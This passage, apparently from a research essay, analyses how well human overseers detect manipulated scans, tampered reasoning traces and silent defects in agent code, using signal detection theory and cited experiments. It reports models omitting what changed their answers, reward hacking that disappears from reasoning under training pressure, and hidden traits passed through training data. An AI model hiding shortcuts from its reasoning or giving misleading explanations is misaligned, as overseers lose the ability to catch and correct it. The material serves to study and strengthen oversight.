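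The result is also more reassuring than it should be, partly because the watch lasted only 12 minutes. In addition, the researchers excluded 20 of the 200 people because their d′ fell below 0.25 in at least one block of the test. They meant to remove people who had misunderstood the instructions, but this rule would also have removed anyone whose attention collapsed.

Other tests with numbers have found much larger losses. Gyles and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. At most 2% of its items were signals, compared with 20% in their own test. In experiments from 1984, at most 10% of items were signals, and several versions of the task found drops of 10 points or more over 40 minutes. In one version with a complicated rule, detection improved. These tasks differed in several ways, so rarity may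 not be the cause of the larger losses. Still, overseers should not assume that reading protects them from the decrement.

### Rare targets

Rarity affects detection even without a long watch. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. Targets appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows. People made more hits and more false alarms when targets were common, because they were more willing to report one. Over time they became less willing to report targets, especially when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed the same.

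In the 1970s, Angus Craig suggested that part of the vigilance decrement comes from observers learning how rare signals are. On his account, observers tend to match how often they say "yes" to how often signals occur. They usually begin by expecting too many signals, perhaps because researchers put plenty in the practice session, and say "yes" less often as they learn the true rate. Craig found support for this explanation in the results of 30 published studies.

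An overseer's training could have the same effect. A course in which half the examples contain tampering will teach people to expect it, and they will then spend months unlearning that expectation. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who practise with frequent signals do better afterwards, even when signals become rare. But the Army's 1961 summary found that the benefit lasted only as long as signals stayed frequent.

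*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, reports the best-known experiment on rarity. Participants looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

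People searching for something rare tend to give up sooner, as well as demanding more evidence before they report finding it. When most searches find nothing, a quick "nothing here" is nearly always correct. A radiologist with forty cases to approve has the same incentive to answer quickly, and could miss a manipulation in a corner of the scan by stopping before looking there.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses might be slips of the finger. People who have pressed "no" hundreds of times may press it again just as they notice a target. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Later experiments by Wolfe's group with harder, more realistic pictures still found many misses after corrections, so slips seem to matter most in simple, fast searches. An overseer who clicks "approve" all day may well make such slips,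 and an undo button would help correct them.

The rarity of threats also affects professionals. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 new US airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. However, they received feedback only in the session with frequent threats, which came after the sessions with rare ones, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

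A study of breast-cancer screening is closer to the head scans. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a test session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Those six knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful, so rarity might not account for the whole difference.

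More recent research has confirmed the effect but also found conditions that reverse it. *A Behavioural Perspective of Visual Search and the Low Prevalence Effect* (Hollands, 2024) describes rare items as being missed disproportionately often. But David Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that when blue dots became rare, people widened their idea of "blue" and started calling purplish dots blue.

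In 2021, Wanyi Lyu and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these results. When targets were rare, participants who were told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to report a target, while those who got no feedback became more willing.

When overseers flag a clean scan, somebody usually investigates and tells them it was a false alarm, but when they approve an altered one, they probably hear nothing. None of these experiments tested such one-sided feedback, but it seems more likely to make overseers flag fewer scans than more, because the only mistakes they learn about are false alarms.

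### The best criterion for rare manipulations

A stricter criterion is often the correct response to rarity. Suppose that a share p of items is altered, and that an overseer has gathered an amount of evidence x about one of them, measured from the midpoint between the averages for clean and altered items. Reporting it makes sense if staying silent has the higher expected cost:

P(altered, given x) × cost of a miss > P(clean, given x) × cost of a false alarm

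Before looking, the odds that the item is altered are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often altered items produce that amount of evidence than clean ones do. Rearranging the inequality, the overseer should report the item when the likelihood ratio is greater than

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

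For two bell curves of equal width whose averages are d′ apart, the likelihood ratio at x is e raised to the power d′x. Setting this equal to β and taking the natural logarithm gives the best position for the cut-off:

c = ln β / d′

If one item in 1,000 is altered and both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 999 and its natural logarithm is 6.9. At d′ = 1, the best c is therefore also 6.9, and an overseer who used it would catch fewer than one altered item in ten billion. In practice, the overseer should approve everything, because doing so is right 99.9% of the time and faint evidence can hardly ever overcome odds of 999 to 1.

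If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of altered items, so β is 1 and the best c is 0. If 10 of 10,000 items are altered, the overseer would catch about 7 of them and raise about 3,080 false alarms. About one report in 450 would be correct. With a lapse rate of 15%, and the same 10% chance of guessing "yes" as before, the overseer would catch about 6.

The table shows the best results an attentive overseer could expect from checking 10,000 items, 10 of them altered. Each entry gives the number of altered items caught, followed by the number of false alarms.

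| Sensitivity | Errors cost the same | A miss costs 100 times as much | A miss costs 999 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 0 caught, 0 false | 0.4 caught, 25 false | 6.9 caught, 3,080 false |
| d′ = 2 | 0.1 caught, 0 false | 4.4 caught, 157 false | 8.4 caught, 1,585 false |
| d′ = 3 | 2.1 caught, 0.7 false | 7.7 caught, 117 false | 9.3 caught, 667 false |

Raising d′ helps far more than telling people to be suspicious. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an overseer with a d′ of 1 catches almost none of the altered items, while one with a d′ of 3 catches three-quarters of them. For comparison, people in the bird-photograph study probably had a d′ of around 2 at ε = 8.

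Real overseers cannot calculate c, because nobody knows how often manipulations occur or exactly how much harm they do. Overseers also learn slowly from experience. If one scan in 1,000 were manipulated, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would see a manipulated one about once every 25 working days, and would not recognise all of them.

If the radiologist instead matched the number of reports to the number of targets, as Craig proposed, they would report about 10 items in 10,000 when 10 are altered. At d′ = 1, nearly all those reports would be false alarms, and the radiologist would catch only about 2% of the manipulations.

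Small increases in willingness to report can still improve detection. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*, a history of the laboratory where Broadbent worked, describes a sonar study that confirmed this prediction of signal detection theory: operators who accepted slightly more false reports correctly detected many more targets. The table suggests why this works best for sensitive observers. At d′ = 3, going from almost no false alarms to 117 in 10,000 raises the number of signals detected from about 2 to almost 8. At d′ = 1, accepting 25 false alarms adds less than half a detection on average.

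Employers influence the criterion through the consequences overseers experience. In an experiment that the Army's summary cites, people who were penalized each time they checked and found no signal later checked far less often. A hospital may believe a missed manipulation is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm. But a radiologist who loses ten minutes to every false alarm and never hears about the misses may feel that the two errors are equally bad, or that false alarms are worse. If the errors are weighted that way, the radiologist's best response at d′ = 1 is to approve every scan.

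## Whether readers can detect manipulated reasoning and flawed agent work

Many overseers spend more time reading what an agent has written than looking at images. The radiologist's agent might show a reasoning trace that compares the new scan with an old one, reviews the patient's medicines and concludes that the case can wait. If somebody has tampered with this trace, the false sentence looks the same as the true ones, with no grain that the radiologist could find by zooming in.

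A reader can miss manipulated reasoning or flawed agent work because they don't know enough about the subject to see that a step is wrong, or because there is too much to read. According to Mitchell and colleagues, someone supervising an agent has to follow its reasoning, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them, its plans and its exchanges with other components. Some of this changes or disappears before anyone can review it. The text may also contain no evidence of the manipulation, in which case even an expert with enough time to read all of it would miss it.

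### How far the comparison with faint signals goes

Signal detection theory applies to reading as well as to detecting faint lights and sounds. A reader who thinks one step looks slightly off must still decide whether to report it, so hit rates, false-alarm rates, d′ and the criterion all apply. As in perceptual tasks, readers' attention lapses, and they can become reluctant to report problems that are rare.

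The comparison fails on signal strength. Researchers can double ε and expect people to notice an alteration more often, but text has no such scale. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph may change nothing important. Nobody can therefore draw a general psychometric function for false statements or give a threshold for noticing them. Detection also depends heavily on what the reader knows. The mistake in "The patient takes apixaban, so the risk of bleeding is low" is obvious only to readers who know that apixaban is a blood thinner.

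Readers can also gather new evidence. Someone watching for a faint flash has only what reaches their eyes, but a reader can look up the medicine, redo a calculation or open the old scan. A reader's d′ therefore depends heavily on what they decide to check, because one well-chosen check may make a hopeless judgement easy and a badly chosen one may add nothing.

### What people catch when asked to look for errors

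In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one explanation of a model's moral judgment. The model had judged whether a social situation, presented in a picture and a short description, was acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning and damaged some of it by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

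| Reasoning shown | Share of readers who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 0.75 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages, with 15.5% as the false-alarm rate. They describe the whole group, since each person made only one judgement. If some people report errors much more readily than others, the pooled d′ will be a little lower than a typical reader's.

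Missing steps were the hardest to detect, probably because every remaining sentence can be true. The reader has to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in the reasoning that six models produced on their own.

Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. This would lower a 50% chance of reporting one to 38%. The published effect combines sound and damaged reasoning, so confident wording may have made readers more reluctant to report anything rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

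People who agreed with the model's verdict were less likely to have reported an error. Agreement may have discouraged close reading, but participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may instead have made them less likely to agree.

An overseer who has a queue of cases and isn't asked about errors in each one would probably do worse. On the other hand, a radiologist can check a claim about a scan against the scan, whereas moral judgements have no agreed answer to look up.

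Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who tried to diagnose errors in models' reasoning traces, complained that the text was too long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track when a model corrected itself or went back to an earlier idea. Some concentrated on the initial plan, others on key assumptions or on repetition, and several resorted to searching the web. Two overseers who read the same trace may therefore focus on quite different parts of it.

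### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

A reader who finds a strange sentence in a reasoning trace may not know whether it affected what the agent did. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell by reading the trace.

In one study, researchers had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 easy arithmetic problems. For each target sentence in the reasoning, they deleted each earlier sentence in turn, except the one just before the target, and had the model write the target again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as having influenced the target. They then showed 80 people with university degrees the target and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it. Participants also saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence.

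Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a four-way choice, that is a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.15. The best participant scored 48%. Those with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

Accuracy differed widely between the models. Participants were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% of the time about Qwen3, which is below the 25% or so expected from guessing. The Qwen3 score suggests that participants shared a mistaken idea of how the text worked. It could also be due to chance in the choice of questions, because the 4,000 answers covered only 50 questions.

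On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Asking several colleagues to read the same trace may therefore help less than expected, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

One of the questions also shows a weakness of the test. It is about a man who runs several 60-metre sprints a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence differently, but it may still have gone on to do the same sum. A reader would naturally pick the sentence that gives the distance, and would be marked wrong for failing to predict how the model would phrase its next step, despite understanding the arithmetic.

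The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people would notice a false statement. It does suggest that they can't tell from reading alone whether a suspicious or harmless-looking sentence made any difference.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares the connections between reasoning steps that the wording implies with connections measured inside a model working on competition mathematics. The measured connections predicted the implied ones only slightly better than a rule that picks the nearest earlier steps. Some of this mismatch may come from the measurement, which becomes noisier as steps get further apart.

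A model can reach the right answer even when its reasoning trace is nonsense. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on reasoning taken from unrelated problems. They never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved 82% of problems like those in their training. The setup was deliberately artificial, and the paper notes that such models may still do useful work internally. Still, the result means that readers can't infer from a broken step that the answer is wrong, or from a tidy argument that the answer came from it.

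Tone is no better a guide to whether reasoning is correct. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models expressed an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5 in wrong reasoning and 4.87 in correct reasoning. A classifier based on surface features of the text separated the two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.59 (a d′ of about 0.32), while a tool that reads a model's internal activity reached 0.95. A person can do better than the surface classifier by checking the argument, but probably not much better by skimming for hesitant language.

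### When the text leaves out the evidence

A model's reasoning sometimes omits what changed its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions and checking the reasoning whenever a hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old, and the rates varied with the kind of hint.

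In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and altered the models' reasoning to include a reason for leaving out an obvious choice. The reason was either blatantly unacceptable, such as hatred of humans, or superficially plausible. Without the alteration, the obvious choice appeared in more than 99% of lists. After answering, the models had to explain the omission.

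| Model | Obvious choice still listed: blatant / plausible reason | Real reason given when asked: blatant / plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The models usually gave another respectable-sounding explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. But some of the low percentages may overstate the problem. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question in all 30,000 cases, including those where the obvious choice was still on the list and the model had no omission to explain. If DeepSeek-R1 gave the planted reason only when it had left the item out, its rate rises from 35.3% of all cases to about 63% of the cases with an omission. The same adjustment raises its result for blatant reasons only from 5.1% to 7%.

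In this experiment, the evidence of tampering appeared in plain words in the trace. An overseer could have found it there, but the agent would usually have said something else if asked to explain itself. An interface that replaces the trace with the agent's explanation can therefore remove the only visible evidence of tampering.

Training can also remove evidence from the reasoning trace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a good score without doing the task as intended, a behavior known as reward hacking. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning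 would have concluded that training was going well.

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones grew from about 11 to 46.

The effect on a reader can be worked out in the same way as the effect of lapses. If s is the silent share, H the hit rate when the text mentions a shortcut, and F the false-alarm rate, then

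hit rate = (1 − s)H + sF

A good reader with H at 90% and F at 5% would catch 80% of shortcuts at the start of this training run and 59% at the end. The reader is just as accurate at the end, so rest would not reverse the 21-point drop. The calculation assumes that the reader sees only the reasoning. A shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention might still be noticeable in the finished work.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore likely caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and the model took the shortcuts on its own, without an outsider's manipulation. An overseer would face the same difficulty with outside manipulation, because a decrease in suspicious sentences can mean either that there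 are fewer problems or that the model mentions them less often.

Reasoning text often contains useful evidence. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. This could expose reward hacking far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. The result shows that the reasoning contained evidence of reward hacking, but not whether a person would have found it, since GPT-4o doesn't tire when reading long traces.

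### Traits that readers cannot see in training data

People also review training data, which can carry a signal that no reader would recognise. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed one model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second model, the "student", on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

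The same thing happened when the trait was harmful and the training text was readable by people. A teacher model that behaved badly wrote step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems, and the researchers discarded any that were wrong or showed any sign of bad behaviour. Student models trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than students of a normal teacher.

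The likely explanation is that training a student model to copy a teacher model's output shifts the student's internal settings towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small step of training when both models start from the same settings. In their experiments, the trait generally failed to pass between models with different base models.

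Unlike a tampered trace that the interface never displays, the owl-loving model's numbers are on the screen. They must differ statistically from ordinary numbers, or they could not have had a different effect, so d′ is above zero in principle for an ideal observer. For a person reading the lists, d′ is probably zero in practice, because nothing in them suggests owls. Other models that examined the data could not reliably identify the trait either.

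The finding applies to people who vet training data rather than those who watch an agent at work. A reviewer who reads every example and finds nothing objectionable has checked only what the examples say, and the student model may have learned something else from them.

### Flawed work that passes its checks

Overseers often see finished work with some sign that it is fine, such as a row of green ticks. A silent defect is an error in an agent's work that passes the checks the overseer is shown. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find such defects in code.

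Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and in the other two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them at the start that the checks covered only basic functions.

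Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall figure would have been quite different with other defects.

In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had resolved the defect, so the ratings gave almost no indication of which code was faulty.

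Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from unsuccessful ones. Successful attempts took almost twice as long (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect after finding it.

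Few people simply trusted the green ticks. The researchers traced what participants did on each task, and their counts show where the 43 misses arose:

| How far the participant got | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a sensible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
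| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code for a customer's running balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. The faulty lines were on the screen the whole time, but participants had to think of the right question to recognize the error.

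In 34 of the misses, participants never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. A lower threshold for reporting defects would not have helped much in these cases, because participants had no doubtful findings to report. It could have helped only if suspicion had led them to try different tests. In another five misses, participants had the evidence but misunderstood it.

Participants learned their results after the first three tasks. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, which they did more than 90% of the time in both halves, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice with the tasks may account for some of this improvement.

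A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 41%. Overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (38.9%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

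The defects were planted errors rather than attacks designed to get past a particular reviewer, so deliberate tampering could be harder to find. In other ways, the test made defects easier to find than they would be in practice. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, far more than most programmers would expect from a current agent, and each task involved a single function. The main results also omit how often participants wrongly suspected correct code, so readers can't calculate d′.

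### How reliable automation leads to over-trust

Before the experiment, Dissanayake's team interviewed 12 regular AI users, whose accounts suggest how people come to stop checking. One said they examined an agent's work at first but stopped once the agent seemed to be doing well. Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Designers automate a task partly because people do it unreliably, then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. That person's skill fades without practice, and they lose track of what is going on because they rarely have to step in. Better automation leaves them less prepared for the few occasions when they must take over, which also tend to be the difficult ones.

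In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants handled two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in if it missed a fault. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People whose only job was to watch the gauges did not have this trouble noticing failures. The researchers called the problem complacency, and it seems to come from people turning their attention to other tasks. A radiologist who has forty cases to approve and works with an agent that is usually right is in much the same position as the participants who also had flight tasks.

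People who review agents' work have many convenient reasons to stop checking it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time and are usually right, so experience confirms them.

Some loss of vigilance is reasonable. Suppose an overseer begins with no idea how often an agent fails and learns from its record. A standard rule for this situation, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, puts the chance that the next piece of work is faulty at 1/(n + 2) after n successes in a row. For an overseer with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, the best criterion then gives these hit rates:

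| Successes in a row | Chance the next is faulty | Hit rate at the best criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 8 | 10% | 46% |
| 98 | 1% | 10% |

One success by the agent should lower an overseer's hit rate only slightly. By the same rule, the rate would be 91% just after a failure and would fall only to 84% after one correct task. The fall in the coding experiment, from 50% to 9.1%, was far steeper. If it wasn't due to chance, participants probably relaxed as soon as the agent's work looked normal, instead of keeping a running estimate of its reliability.

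Laplace's rule also assumes that failures keep arising in the same way as before. That is fair for an agent's own mistakes, but someone who tampers with its inputs can choose when to do it, and may well choose an agent that people have stopped checking. After a thousand correct reports, a hospital knows that its agent rarely makes accidental mistakes, but the hospital has learned very little about the chance that somebody has altered the next scan.

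## Ways to make human detection better

A hospital that wants to catch more altered scans can change what the screen shows, what question the radiologist answers, how many people look at each scan, or how they work. A better display raises sensitivity (d′). Incentives and feedback mostly move the criterion (c), and breaks lower the lapse rate (λ).

If a manipulation leaves no trace on the screen, d′ is zero, and only changing what people are shown can raise it. Breaks, bonuses and side-by-side tests don't help, because the original and manipulated pictures look the same. Adding reviewers doesn't help either, because averaging their opinions adds no information if none of them can see a difference.

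### Strengthening the signal

A first step is to show the overseer exactly what the model receives. A radiologist, for example, may be looking at a full-size scan while the agent reads a smaller copy, along with the patient's notes and any text stored in the file. If somebody has tampered with the notes, examining the scan will not reveal it.

Some text characters are invisible, and some letters from different alphabets look identical, so two notes that look the same to a person can be different inputs to a model. An interface can make these differences visible by marking each such character. This would cause some false alarms, because Persian spelling and many emoji use invisible characters legitimately.

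Showing every input in full can also hinder detection. Gaube and colleagues list badly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the things that stop overseers noticing a cue, and a full display may create both problems. If the hospital has a trusted copy of an input, such as the scan as it left the scanner, the interface can show only how the current version differs from it. Software can also make this comparison and raise an alarm.

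Engineers who study image compression have a similar problem, since they need viewers to judge nearly invisible losses, and they have worked out how to make these faint differences visible. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes the method in JPEG AIC-3, a standard for testing high-quality compression. The method enlarges the picture to twice its size, doubles the difference between the original and the compressed version in every colour channel, and switches between the two ten times a second, so anything that differs appears to flicker. Viewers see two of these pictures and choose the one that flickers more, or answer "Not sure".

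By a rough calculation, doubling both the difference and the size of the picture should make the fine grain of an adversarial perturbation visible even without the flicker. One-step grain at 20 cycles per degree has a contrast of about 1.7%, well below the 5% to 10% that people need to see it. Doubling the difference raises the contrast to about 3.4%, and doubling the picture's size lowers the grain to 10 cycles per degree, where people need only about 2%.

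*Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested these techniques on seven kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and compression, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The techniques made people more sensitive to small differences, so it took fewer answers to reach the same accuracy. None of the distortions was designed to fool a model, but flicker and magnification should work on any difference between two pictures.

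Flicker and magnification also make harmless differences easier to see. If the hospital's archive compresses its scans, every scan will flicker when alternated with the scanner's original, and the overseer has to learn which flicker to ignore. Magnification also makes a change look more important than it is. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024), which proposes the AIC-3 method, addresses this by also having viewers compare the pictures without magnification, and treats the scale from those comparisons as the authoritative one.

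A comparison can reveal tampering only if the trusted copy is free of it. If the tampering happened inside the scanner, both versions contain it and nothing flickers. Reasoning traces are harder to check this way because a model that runs the same task twice will usually write different text, so there is no original to compare with. A partial substitute is the audit Mitchell and colleagues recommend, which checks an agent's summary of its work against the raw log of its actions. This can expose a false account of what the agent did, but not a false reason for doing it.

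Breast-cancer screening offers a test of how a better picture compares with a second pair of eyes. An ordinary mammogram flattens the breast into one image, so overlapping tissue can hide a tumour. Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs thin slices. In an Oslo trial with 24,301 women, reported in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, each woman's images were read four times, twice with each technique:

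| Images | Cancers found in one reading | Cancers found in the other | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mammograms | 146 | 152 | 175 |
| Tomosynthesis | 194 | 189 | 227 |

One reading of the better images found more cancers than two readings of the ordinary ones. Because this compares only the number of cancers found, some of the gain could come from readers being more willing to call women back. Still, a difference this large is good evidence for improving the images before adding readers.

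The display also matters when overseers check text. *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments in which people validated information that an AI system had extracted. One experiment changed the information people received before the task, and the other changed how the interface presented information during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. A hospital should therefore test a new display on its own overseers before assuming it is an improvement.

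### Changing the question

Overseers usually judge one item at a time, which makes faint differences hard to detect. Men and colleagues explain that researchers who measure image quality prefer comparisons because people who rate single pictures interpret words like "good" and "fair" differently, and their ratings are not very sensitive to small differences. Choosing between two pictures is easier and quicker, and it gives the most precise results.

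Signal detection theory predicts part of this advantage. With a sensitivity (d′) of 1, an unbiased observer who sees one image and answers yes or no is right 69% of the time. The same observer is right 76% of the time when choosing between a clean image and an altered one, because the second image provides more evidence even though the observer's sensitivity is unchanged. Direct comparison may help further, because the observer no longer has to remember what a normal scan looks like.

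If there is no clean copy, the overseer can compare cases with one another. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people searching for a rare target picked the item that most resembled it instead of saying whether it was present. This completely removed the usual rise in misses when targets are rare. But people using this method pick something even when there is no target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a step in which people said whether the item they had picked was the target, the misses came back.

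The prevalence effect therefore seems to arise in the yes-or-no decision. A hospital could avoid that decision by having the radiologist pick the most suspicious scan in each batch of 20 and sending it for a thorough technical check. With a d′ of 1, the radiologist would pick an altered scan from its batch about 23% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. If 10 out of 10,000 scans were altered, this would catch two or three of them and require 500 checks.

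That is still a low detection rate, no better than a yes-or-no judgement would achieve with the same number of false alarms. The advantage of choosing from each batch is that the radiologist's criterion can't drift. At a d′ of 1, a radiologist who considers misses and false alarms equally bad would approve all 10,000 scans, while one who must choose from each batch keeps sending the most suspicious scans for the technical check. The method makes sense only if that check is much more reliable than the radiologist and practical to run 500 times.

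### Pooling reviewers

Suppose that n reviewers judge the same item and somebody averages their ratings. Averaging leaves the distance between clean and altered items unchanged, but it reduces the noise. If each reviewer's noise has a variance of 1 and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Dividing the distance by the square root of this gives

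d′ for n reviewers = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

When errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the group's d′ grows with the square root of n. When ρ is above 0, the group's d′ can't exceed the individual d′ divided by √ρ, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all reviewers make. The table shows the effect for reviewers who each have a d′ of 1.

| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
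| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.03 | 1.41 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.16 | 1.41 |

In practice, pooling reviewers' judgments cannot reliably detect very faint signals. People's lean toward a machine's mistake at ε = 2 has a d′ of 0.07, so reaching a d′ of 2 would take (2/0.07)², or about 800, independent reviewers. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the pooled d′ could not exceed 0.22, however many reviewers there were.

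The formula applies when reviewers rate how suspicious they are, which gives more information than a yes or no. Five independent reviewers with a d′ of 1 and no bias would each catch 69% of altered items and wrongly flag 31% of clean ones. A majority vote would catch 83% and wrongly flag 17%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.87, compared with 2.24 for averaged ratings.

The voting rule also sets the group's criterion. If one vote out of five is enough to raise an alarm, the same group catches nearly every altered item but flags 84% of the clean ones. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven people voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal. They did best with a simple majority and worse as the required majority grew. A hospital that needs two-thirds of a panel to agree before it investigates a scan may therefore judge scans less accurately than it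 would with a simple majority.

The best evidence that pooling judgements works with experts comes from radiology. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' independent judgements of mammograms using several rules, including majority voting. Under every rule, the combined judgements detected more of the cancers and led to fewer callbacks of healthy women than the judgements of single radiologists.

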